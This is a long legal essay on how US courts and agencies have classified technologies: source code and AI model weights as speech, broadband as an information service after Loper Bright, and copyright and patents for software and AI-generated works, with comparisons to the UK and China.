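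Fletcher's opinion struck down a restriction on code, but it is no longer a precedent, and none of these appeals left a binding ruling that did the same. *Junger* is a precedent that source code is speech, but it leaves open how far the government may regulate it. *Corley* is a precedent both that code is speech and that the government may regulate it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether code is speech, whereas it soon repeated as settled law the idea that corporations are persons, which also started from a weak source.

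### Prescription data and a locked iPhone

Lawyers who want wider First Amendment coverage often cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling individual doctors' prescribing records to drug companies for use in marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". That statement would cover almost any computer file, but it is a dictum rather than part of the holding. Kennedy added that Vermont would lose even if the records were a mere commodity, because the state had singled out drug marketers and their message.

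Apple cited the encryption cases in 2016 when it fought a federal magistrate's order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The phone was the work phone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple mainly argued that no statute allowed such an order, but it also argued that code is speech, so the order forced it to speak. The government replied that nobody outside Apple would see the software. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objections. A judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple over a different iPhone, but only on the statutory argument.

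### Files for printing guns

In 2013 the State Department applied the arms-export rules that Bernstein had fought to Defense Distributed, a Texas company, telling it to take down its files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the rules while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication.

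*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how the dispute then moved to New Jersey. The state's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing the files to residents, and in November 2018 the legislature made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company and a gun-rights group sued.

The Third Circuit unanimously rejected their claim in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that anyone who claims coverage must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Under her opinion, courts should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what message, if any, it conveys.

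Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use and can't carry out a task just because someone has written it. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, but that doesn't make the robbery speech. She thought the gun files were more like aeronautical charts, which contain information but which pilots use as tools. An earlier court had compared such charts to a compass.

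The courts never fully examined the gun files themselves. The company's complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining what each one did or said. The trial judge had invited the company to add this information, but it refused. The title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), by Everytown Law, a gun-control group that supported New Jersey, therefore slightly overstates the result, since a better-prepared plaintiff could still win. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, because the Third Circuit had not previously said that code could be speech.

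The court refused to rehear the case on 10 April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August, and New Jersey's response was due a month later, according to Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. In their petition, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) say the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. They are right about the Sixth Circuit, which required no evidence of expressive use beyond the fact that programmers communicate in source code.

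The statute in *Corley* has also survived newer challenges. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to block its use against an engineer who wanted to publish code for getting around video encryption. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law regulates what such code does.

### How much code to cover

Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, argued that the First Amendment should presumptively cover any communication in which the speaker means to be understood through the ordinary meaning of the words, even if a machine can also follow them. The law professor Robert Post quotes and answers him in *Encryption Source Code* (2000).

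The practical argument for broad First Amendment coverage is that it does little to stop the government from regulating code. Richey assumed that code was covered and the Second Circuit held that it was, yet the government's position prevailed both times. Coverage does make officials give reasons, which they did not have to do when they kept Bernstein waiting for three years. A test like Krause's puts the burden on the publisher instead. A programmer with four pages of code might need a lawyer and expert witnesses before a court would consider whether the restriction was sensible.

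The opposing argument is based on how widely code is used, including in cars, home appliances and medical devices. Suppose a regulator orders a carmaker to fix software that applies the brakes too late. If the brakes were mechanical, a court would ask only whether the regulator had acted lawfully and reasonably. If all code is speech, the carmaker can also demand proof that the order burdens no more speech than necessary. The regulator would probably win, but only after a constitutional lawsuit, and a company with enough money could bring one over every rule it disliked.

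The government also cannot count on intermediate scrutiny. The Second Circuit chose that test based on the law's purpose, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by its topic must face strict scrutiny even if its purpose is innocent. The 2022 ruling in Washington suggests that laws about what code does still avoid strict scrutiny. A broad Supreme Court holding that code is speech would invite the argument that they must face it, and no statute could undo that holding.

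The narrow view seems right about code inside a product, which nobody is meant to read, but the broad view is more persuasive about code published for others to study. DeCSS and the gun files are hard cases because publishing the text also distributes the tool.

### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Some companies keep them secret, while others let anyone download them. Opponents of limits on publishing weights argue that Bernstein's case protects publication. American courts have hardly tested such limits. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced licensing rules for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, with an exemption for weights already published. It abandoned the rules that May.

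Fletcher's reasoning doesn't transfer easily to weights. She relied on the fact that programmers write source code for people to read. Nobody writes weights, and nobody can read them the way programmers read source code. At 5,000 numbers a page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill 14 million pages. But researchers study weights with software, and publish them so that others can check their results. Under Krause's test, a laboratory that shares a small model alongside a paper would have a better claim to protection as speech than a company that ships a model as a finished product.

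Supporters of coverage can also rely on the rights of readers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, cites a 1959 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made booksellers liable for obscene books they had not read. The Court reasoned that booksellers who feared liability would stock fewer books, so the public would have less to read. Barthold is defending what models generate, but a ban on publishing weights would similarly restrict the public's access. He also argues that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and decides what a model will refuse to do.

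Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, *Corley* suggests that a law aimed at what they do would face only intermediate scrutiny. But the distinction between function and expression is harder to apply to a language model than to DeCSS. Unlocking a disc, as DeCSS did, conveys no ideas, whereas a language model's main function is to produce text. If a state banned the publication of weights because the model can produce instructions for making a dangerous virus, it would regulate both what the weights do and what people can learn from them. A court that treats the model's output as speech might apply strict scrutiny to such a law. The state could perhaps still defend a ban limited to instructions for weapons, but it would have much more trouble defending a ban on models that give answers it considers politically misleading.

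## Broadband as an information service, 2002 to 2025

The legal classification of broadband internet access in the United States changed repeatedly until a court settled it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and cable companies, classified cable broadband as an "information service" in 2002. It moved broadband to a stricter category in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017 and restored the stricter category in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had only ever allowed broadband to be classified as an information service.

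### The two categories

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines telecommunications as carrying information of the customer's choosing between points the customer chooses, "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this to the public, as a telephone company does, provides a telecommunications service. An information service offers "a capability for" storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. Everyone agrees that Netflix and Google provide information services.

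A company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier, a category that also includes railways. It must charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike, let other networks connect to its own and pay into a fund that subsidises service. The FCC can waive duties it finds unnecessary, but it can't impose common-carrier duties on an information service.

Most of the dispute has been about net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow particular websites, or favour those that pay. In 2008 the FCC reprimanded Comcast, a cable company, for secretly slowing a file-sharing system, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set that order aside in 2010. In 2014 the court struck down most of a broader set of rules because the FCC had imposed common-carrier duties on companies it still classified as information services. The FCC therefore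 had to reclassify broadband to get lasting net neutrality rules.

### The first label and *Brand X*

In the late 1990s, more than 90% of households with internet access used dial-up. A telephone company carried the call to an internet provider, which usually owned no lines. The two legal categories suited this arrangement. The telephone company provided telecommunications, and in 1998 the FCC told Congress that the internet provider offered an information service.

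Cable broadband was harder to classify because one company owned the line and provided internet access. In March 2002 the FCC voted three to one that the combination was a single information service. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, challenged the decision because common-carrier rules could have given it access to the cable companies' lines. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Brand X. It had held in 2000, before the FCC took a position, that cable broadband was partly a telecommunications service.

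The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The justices disagreed about what a cable company "offers". Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a car dealer offers cars, not engines and chassis, so a cable company could be offering internet access without separately offering transmission. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, compared the cable company to a pizzeria that delivers and so can't deny that it offers delivery.

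Thomas did not have to decide which reading was better because of a doctrine called Chevron deference, named after a 1984 case about air pollution. Under the doctrine, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if the judges preferred another or the agency had changed its mind. *Brand X* added that an agency could depart from a court's earlier reading unless the court had found the statute unambiguous. The Ninth Circuit had not found the statute unambiguous in its 2000 decision, so the FCC's reading prevailed.

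### Three reclassifications

The FCC has five commissioners, at most three of whom can belong to one party, and a new president's party usually gains a majority. All three later reclassifications passed on party lines.

| Date | Decision | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | FCC | 3–1 | Information service (cable) |
| June 2005 | Supreme Court, *Brand X* | 6–3 | Upheld the 2002 ruling |
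| February 2015 | FCC | 3–2 | Telecommunications service |
| June 2016 | D.C. Circuit | 2–1 | Upheld the 2015 order |
| December 2017 | FCC | 3–2 | Information service |
| October 2019 | D.C. Circuit | 3–0 on this point | Upheld the 2017 repeal |
| April 2024 | FCC | 3–2 | Telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | 3–0 | Information service, as the best reading |

In 2015 the FCC reasoned that people now bought broadband mainly to reach other companies' services, rather than for the email and home pages that early providers had bundled with it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reading as permissible and, three years later, the opposite one. Judge Patricia Millett joined the second decision because she thought *Brand X* required it, but she worried that the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service".

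The rules in force changed less often than the table suggests. Common-carrier status applied to broadband only from June 2015 to June 2018, because the courts suspended the 2024 order before it took effect.

### The end of Chevron deference

The Supreme Court abandoned Chevron deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring-fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The vote was 6–2 in *Loper Bright* and 6–3 in a companion case, because Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took no part in *Loper Bright*, according to the American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*.

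Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts reviewing an agency's action to "decide all relevant questions of law". He wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that courts must determine that meaning themselves. In his view, ambiguity alone does not show that Congress wanted an agency to choose the meaning. Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreeing, used broadband as his example of how deference to agencies let the law change without any change to the statute.

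The end of Chevron deference matters well beyond broadband. Under Chevron, an agency could revise a classification when the technology or the government changed. Now a court decides what the statute means, and later courts follow that reading under the strict form of stare decisis that applies to statutes. The agency can argue for a different reading, but it can't adopt one on its own authority.

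*Loper Bright* also gives early agency classifications a new advantage over later corrections. The Court said that an agency's interpretation may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has kept to it since. An agency's first answer is therefore evidence of what the statute has always meant.

### The Sixth Circuit's reading

Broadband companies challenged the 2024 order in several appeals courts, and a random draw sent the case to the Sixth Circuit. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), decided on 2 January, Judge Richard Griffin wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations".

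Griffin focused on the words "offering of a capability". On his reading, a broadband company doesn't have to store or process information itself. It only has to give customers the ability to retrieve information from others, such as a film on Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that telephone service would then be an information service too, since a caller retrieves information from the person who answers. Griffin replied that the statute refers to stored or recorded information, not a thought in someone's mind. He said a telephone company merely transmits what the speaker creates, and extras such as voicemail do not change the nature of its main service.

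Free Press (2025), an advocacy group that helped defend the order in court, calls this distinction baffling. It points out that telephone calls now travel as binary code, and that much of what people send over the internet is live speech. This is a good objection because a video call is hard to distinguish from a telephone call on Griffin's reasoning. But it doesn't fully answer him, since broadband also gives access to stored data, which he thought was enough to make it an information service.

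Griffin also relied on early history. The FCC had called internet access an information service in 1998, and when the court suspended the order, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton had noted that this reading had been in place for all but three of the previous 28 years. Early classifications therefore already have an advantage in practice. But the 1998 statement was about companies that mostly owned no lines, so it is weaker evidence about companies that own them. The FCC's 2002 ruling is more relevant, though it came six years after the statute.

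Griffin also relied on Section 230, a liability law, in deciding how the government may regulate broadband. Its definition of an "interactive computer service" refers to an information service that provides access to the internet. The FCC answered that the definition applies only within Section 230. Griffin agreed that this limit applies to the defined term, but not to the ordinary words used to explain it.

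The Sixth Circuit's reading is defensible, but the history suggests that careful judges can disagree about what the statute means. In 2000, the Ninth Circuit read the same definitions without deference and reached a different result.

### How firmly the ruling holds

The broadband companies argued that *Brand X* already barred the FCC from reclassifying them. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because *Loper Bright* protects earlier court decisions that a "specific agency action" was lawful, and *Brand X* had upheld only the FCC's 2002 ruling. Courts can therefore take a fresh look at classifications they approved under *Chevron*, which may make some of them less secure.

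The new reading does not bind other appeals courts. The full court refused to rehear the case, and in August 2025 Free Press and its allies decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review it. They expected to lose, partly because Justice Brett Kavanaugh had argued against the 2015 order when he was an appeals judge. According to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025), they also appeared to want to avoid a Supreme Court precedent that could block future FCC rules.

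Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of those allies, said the ruling conflicted with rulings from two other appeals courts and that he expected to take the issue to the Supreme Court in a future case (Broadband Breakfast, *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now*, 2025). The law firm Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* likewise predicts more such conflicts, now that each court must decide for itself the best reading of a statute. A future FCC could try again and hope that the draw sends the case to another court. Even within the Sixth Circuit, a panel's reading is not always final, and Law360's *FCC Data Breach Reg Can't End-Run Congress, 6th Circ. Told* reports that the full court agreed to rehear a decision on a different FCC rule, on data breaches.

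A Supreme Court reading of the statute would be much harder to undo. Yet *Loper Bright* overturned a 40-year-old precedent that Congress could have replaced by statute, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that there was no reason "to wait helplessly for Congress to correct our mistake". The present Court may be more willing to overturn its old readings of statutes than the traditional rule on precedent implies.

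Congress can also keep a classification flexible by expressly telling an agency to define a term. *Loper Bright* cites a labour law that exempts certain companions for the elderly and infirm and has the Secretary of Labor define the terms. It adds that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can leave an agency room for judgment.

The Sixth Circuit tested this exception in the same case. Mobile services count as common carriers if they connect with "the public switched network", and under a 1993 statute the FCC defines that term by regulation. The FCC had defined it to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. Griffin rejected the definition because the phrase meant the telephone network in 1993, and because "the" suggests a single network. The FCC's power to define the term must have some limit, since the FCC could hardly include the postal service. But if the 1993 meaning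 controls, Congress gave the FCC very little to define. Other courts may give agencies more room, but an express delegation does not guarantee that an agency can keep a category up to date.

Congress could settle the matter by amending the 1996 Act. In 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to cancel the FCC's repeal of net neutrality, but the House never voted on it. In 2019 the House voted 232–190 to restore the rules, but the Senate did not take up the bill. After the 2025 ruling, the FCC's outgoing chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked Congress to write "open internet principles" into law, Legal Dive reported, but Congress has not done so. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the new Democratic House to change how Congress oversees broadband. But lawyers in *USTelecom Wants Broadband Permitting Reform, Big Tech USF Contribution in Next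 Congress* (Neenan, 2026) doubt that this will greatly alter the FCC's agenda.

### State laws

The information-service label has had a drawback for the companies that fought for it. The FCC tried in 2017 to stop states from passing their own net neutrality laws, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2019 that the agency lacked the power to impose a blanket ban. California's law survived a challenge in 2022.

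New York went further and regulated prices. A 2021 law requires broadband companies to offer poorer households a plan for $15 or $20 a month (Federalist Society, *Second Circuit Rejects Preemption Challenge to New York's Broadband Rate Regulation*). The Second Circuit upheld the law in April 2024. By classifying broadband as an information service, the FCC had given up its own authority to regulate rates, so it could not stop a state from regulating them. AT&T stopped offering home broadband in New York when the law took effect in January 2025 (Santorelli, 2026).

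Cable companies now want the FCC to block state laws that limit broadband prices. Broadband Breakfast's *Cable Group Wants FCC to Preempt State Broadband Rate Laws* reports that a group of smaller companies relies on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which stops states from effectively prohibiting a "telecommunications service", the category the industry spent two decades trying to keep broadband out of. The companies may be able to argue that price limits also discourage them from building lines that carry telephone calls. In September 2026 a cable group again told the FCC that the agency can block such laws, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

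The Trump administration has also asked the FCC to consider whether state AI laws interfere with its work. *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws*, a law journal article, examines Section 253 among other provisions and concludes that an FCC attempt to block those laws is very unlikely to succeed. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not rely on a court to defer to its reading of the Act.

### Constant change or a permanent answer

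Repeated reclassification makes it hard for companies to plan. A network can take decades to pay for itself, but the FCC voted to repeal its 2015 decision less than three years after making it. Gorsuch said that large companies can hire lawyers to follow the changes and lobby for new ones, but ordinary people often can't. Even Free Press, which wanted the 2024 order to survive, says the back-and-forth "has not been good for anyone".

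The best argument for Chevron was that agencies could learn from experience. The FCC's record on broadband gives that argument limited support. The agency's 2015 order responded to real changes in how people used the internet, but each later reclassification followed a new party majority more closely than any discovery about networks.

A mistaken classification does more harm if it is permanent. Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What’s Next for Broadband Oversight?* argues that broadband resembles telephone service because both need wires and poles, and that the court wrongly grouped it with websites such as Reddit. Senators Ed Markey and Ron Wyden said that the ruling's technical mistakes showed why expert regulators should make such decisions (Senator Markey's office's *Senators Markey and Wyden Blast Sixth Circuit Ruling*). Roberts argues in *Loper Bright* that judges can learn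 from an agency's expertise without having to obey it. That expertise helps a court classify a technology well the first time, but it doesn't let anyone revise the classification when the technology changes.

Locking in broadband's classification probably does only moderate harm, because the service is mature and states can fill some of the regulatory gap. The harm would be greater for a technology that courts classify in its first few years. Congress could reduce the harm in both cases by expressly letting an agency define the category and requiring new evidence about the technology before the agency changes its definition.

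## Copyright and patents: programs as literary works, machine output without an author

American copyright law treats computer programs as literary works, the category that also covers novels. Congress explicitly extended copyright to programs in 1980, on the advice of an expert commission, and a 1994 trade agreement bound most other countries to the same choice. Congress now can't take programs out of copyright without breaking that agreement, whereas it could reclassify broadband with an ordinary statute. The commission saw no need for a new rule on works that people make with computers, because it regarded the computer as a tool. Courts have since ruled that a work or invention with no human originator can't have a copyright or a patent.

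### The commission and its dissenter

The US Copyright Office began registering programs in 1964, though it doubted that they qualified. When Congress rewrote copyright law in 1976, it postponed the question by freezing the rules on computer uses as they stood at the end of 1977 while it waited for advice from the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). Arthur Levine, the commission's former executive director, said in *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives* that it heard more than 100 witnesses.

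In July 1978 CONTU's *Final Report* recommended that the copyright statute expressly cover programs, to the extent that they contain an author's original creation. Programs were expensive to write and cheap to copy, and copyright would still let competitors write their own programs for the same task. CONTU also wanted Congress to periodically review any new law for its effects on competition, prices and culture.

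The novelist John Hersey, one of the commissioners, disagreed in *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*. He accepted that copyright covered a programmer's written plans, but he called the finished program a machine part because it does a job itself instead of telling a person how to do it. He compared it to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that can make a drill advance, pause and withdraw. A cam embodies a list of instructions, but nobody calls it a literary work. Congress had just abandoned the rule from the piano-roll case that people must be able to read a copy. Hersey argued that a recording still delivers its author's music to a listener, while a program communicates only with a machine. He would have ended copyright at the point where a program becomes able to control a computer.

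Hersey also doubted that anyone needed the protection. Programmers wrote about a million programs a year, but owners had registered only 1,205 from 1964 to the end of 1976, and two companies, IBM and Burroughs, accounted for 971 of those (81%). The commission had heard of no theft that contracts, trade-secret law or other existing rules could not deal with. This was good evidence about the 1970s, when most software went to business customers under contract, but weaker evidence about the programs that shops began selling to the public a few years later.

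In December 1980, Congress adopted CONTU's wording almost unchanged in a law mainly about patents, but left out the periodic review. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend such reviews for technology laws, with the measures of success fixed in advance. In 1983 the Third Circuit removed most of the remaining doubt by holding that copyright covered Apple's operating system even as object code.

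### A shorter right, and the treaty that ruled it out

In 1978 the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, published detailed model rules for an alternative to copyright, a separate right in software. It would last 20 years from a program's first sale or use, and never more than 25 years from its creation. For an operating system first sold in 1981, this right would have expired in 2001, while American copyright lasts until the end of 2076 if a company's employees wrote the system. Congress showed that it was willing to create tailored rights in 1984, when it gave the layouts of computer chips their own ten-year protection.

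In 1983, Japan's trade ministry proposed a 15-year right for software, with compulsory licences. The US government and American companies objected, and Japan chose copyright in 1985. Regardless of how well it suited software, copyright had the advantage that existing treaties already obliged countries to protect one another's authors. A country that called programs literary works could therefore seek protection for them abroad without negotiating a new treaty. Each country that chose copyright gave the next a stronger reason to do the same. The European Community followed in 1991.

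TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that all World Trade Organization members must accept, then made the choice binding. Article 10 requires members to protect programs "as literary works", whether in source or object code, which rules out Hersey's dividing line. Copyright must generally last at least 50 years, so a member can't replace it with a 20-year right.

Congress could still repeal copyright in programs despite the treaty, just as it could repeal Section 230, but other members could bring a trade complaint and, if they won, raise tariffs on American goods. In 2000 a WTO panel found that the United States had breached the treaty by letting too many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. Congress never changed the law, and the government paid $3.3 million to European musicians' organisations to cover three years. Ending copyright in software would cost other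 countries far more than this breach did. Owners of existing programs would also argue that the Constitution entitled them to compensation for lost property.

Changing Article 10 of TRIPS would require acceptance by two-thirds of the WTO's 166 members, and would bind only those that accepted it. Members have amended the agreement once, to help poorer countries import medicines. They agreed on the text in 2005, and it took effect in 2017.

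The classification is also deeply embedded, in Bell's sense. Many open-source licences let anyone use a program on condition that they share their changes, and programmers enforce that condition through copyright. Even people who dislike strong copyright would therefore lose something if it no longer covered programs.

### How courts narrowed the protection

CONTU admitted that it would become harder to separate a program's copyrightable text from the process it carries out, and left that problem to the courts. In 1986 the Third Circuit protected a program's overall structure, so a competitor could infringe without copying any code. The Second Circuit rejected this approach in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). It told courts to set aside elements that followed from efficiency, compatibility or common practice, and to compare only what remained. In 1995 the First Circuit held that the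 menu commands of the Lotus spreadsheet were a method of operating it, which copyright does not cover.

The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 of the 2.86 million lines at issue in the Java programming platform, or 0.4%, into Android, its phone system, so that programmers could use commands they already knew. The Court assumed that copyright covered the copied lines but ruled for Google, six to two, because the copying was fair use, an exception for certain socially valuable uses. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had argued against copyright for programs as a law professor in 1970, wrote that traditional copyright concepts are hard to apply to programs because they are mainly functional. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had already decided to protect this kind of code.

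Together these rulings gave competitors much of the freedom that Hersey wanted, without changing the classification. That freedom is expensive to defend, as shown by the suit Oracle filed in 2010, which lasted eleven years. Because people knew of a right that expired sooner and could have adopted it, software copyright comes closer than most examples to the avoidable error that Liebowitz and Margolis could not find in private markets. The harm has probably been modest, because most programs are obsolete within 20 years and the extra decades of protection mainly obstruct people who preserve old software.

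### Who is the author of a computer's output?

In the mid-1960s Abraham Kaminstein, the head of the Copyright Office, asked whether a person or a machine had conceived works made with computers. CONTU answered in 1978 that the computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or typewriter, which did only what people directed it to do. The author was whoever used it, provided they made at least a minimal creative effort. CONTU considered artificial intelligence too speculative to address, citing a letter from John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. It advised Congress and the Copyright Office to keep watching the technology.

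Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this view by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system as its only author and said the machine had created it autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

Judge Patricia Millett reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. The Act assumes that authors own property, sign documents, form intentions and leave heirs, and copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. She treated none of these traits as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, could be authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. A future law that gave AI systems legal personhood would therefore weaken one of her reasons without settling whether they could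 be authors.

Thaler pointed out that a company can already count as the author of what its employees write. The trial court had answered that this rule assigns an existing copyright, and that the machine's output had never had one.

Millett also noted that the Copyright Office had required a human origin since 1973, and inferred that Congress adopted this meaning when it used the word "author" again in 1976. She added that nobody at CONTU's early meetings had suggested that computers were authors. Two months earlier, the Sixth Circuit had used early agency statements about the internet in much the same way. CONTU's silence is weak evidence, because its members thought creative machines were too remote to discuss.

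The decision is narrow. The Copyright Office argued that the Constitution requires a human author, but the court relied only on the statute, so Congress may still be free to change the rule. The court also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he had raised that argument too late. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the US Solicitor General urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, while groups on both sides of the debate asked for a ruling. The Court declined to hear it on 2 March 2026 without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Schneider's *The Final Word?* (2026) calls this the end of the road, at least for now. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so other appeals courts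 can still disagree.

### Inventions

Thaler also sought patents around the world for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, ruled against him because the patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in December 2023. It also rejected his argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a larger panel of judges reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent without examining the merits of the application.

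Under these rulings, people can still patent inventions they make with AI. The UK court said the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. In November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat AI systems like laboratory equipment and ask whether a human conceived the invention. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to emphasise the human contribution, and examiners rarely investigate who really had the idea.

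### Works made partly by AI

Most disputes are about people who used AI and claim the result as their own. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright covers the parts a human created, including creative changes to an AI image and the creative arrangement of several AI images. It also concludes that prompts alone are not enough for copyright, because current tools don't give the user sufficient control through them. The Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI material. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one of them, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for which the Office accepted the text and arrangement but not the individual images.

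To show that users lack control over the output, the Copyright Office asked an image generator for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, and the system added a human hand that was not in the prompt.

This position is stricter than CONTU's, which treated the computer's user as the author. But CONTU assumed that a computer follows directions exactly, and that assumption fails for a system that can produce many different pictures of a cat from the same prompt. A photographer doesn't control every detail either, and American copyright has covered photographs since the nineteenth century.

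Jason Allen makes that comparison in a lawsuit over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He used more than 600 prompts to generate the image, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. The government argues in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he made only modest revisions in Photoshop. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that the Office asked him to exclude the machine-made elements from his claim and rejected the claim when he refused. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

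### Britain and China

Britain has protected works without a human author since 1988. Under section 9(3) of its copyright statute, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it, and the copyright lasts 50 years. The minister responsible, Lord Young, presented this as the first copyright law in the world to address artificial intelligence. The provision also covered weather maps and statistical data.

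The provision may contradict itself. It applies only to original works, but British courts later adopted a test of originality based on an author's personal creative choices. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, says a court would probably not rule that the provision can never apply, but no case has explained how a work with no human author could be original. The government found minimal evidence that anyone used the protection. Of those who answered the relevant questions in its online survey, 78% opposed keeping it. Many came from the creative industries, but AI companies did little to defend it, and OpenAI said that removing it would not affect them. The government proposed to keep monitoring the provision and to remove it unless evidence of its value emerged.

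China has no such provision, but some of its courts have protected AI images under ordinary copyright law. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), a man had used an image generator to make a picture of a young woman and shared it online, and another user published it without permission. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for the man, treating his prompts and settings as his own creative choices. The UK Government describes a later Chinese case in which the winner had also edited the image by hand.

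### One picture under three laws

Suppose an illustrator asks an image generator for a lighthouse in a storm, tries forty prompts and posts the best result online. She then repaints the sky by hand, adds six fishing boats and posts the new version.

In the United States, anyone can copy the first picture. In the Copyright Office's view, trying forty prompts rather than one makes no difference. In the second picture, she owns the copyright in the boats and the new sky, if they are creative enough, but not in the lighthouse. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) explains that copyright in an edited image covers the human's changes but not the AI content underneath. A company that prints the whole second picture on mugs therefore infringes her copyright, but one that crops it to the lighthouse does not. To register the second picture, she must disclose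 the AI material and describe what she added.

In Britain, she might own the copyright in the first picture for 50 years if a court found it original. If Parliament removes section 9(3), she would probably own the copyright only in what she painted. A Chinese court might also give her copyright in the first picture if her prompts and settings showed enough personal choice.

### Mistaken grants and mistaken refusals

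If protecting machine-made works is a mistake, the mistake grows with every new work. A system that generates one image a second makes more than 31 million a year. If Britain repealed its provision in 2028 but left existing rights alone, a qualifying image made in 2027 would stay protected until the end of 2077. Taking away existing rights would invite claims for compensation. But no treaty clearly requires Britain to protect works without a human author, so Parliament can use an ordinary statute to stop new rights from arising.

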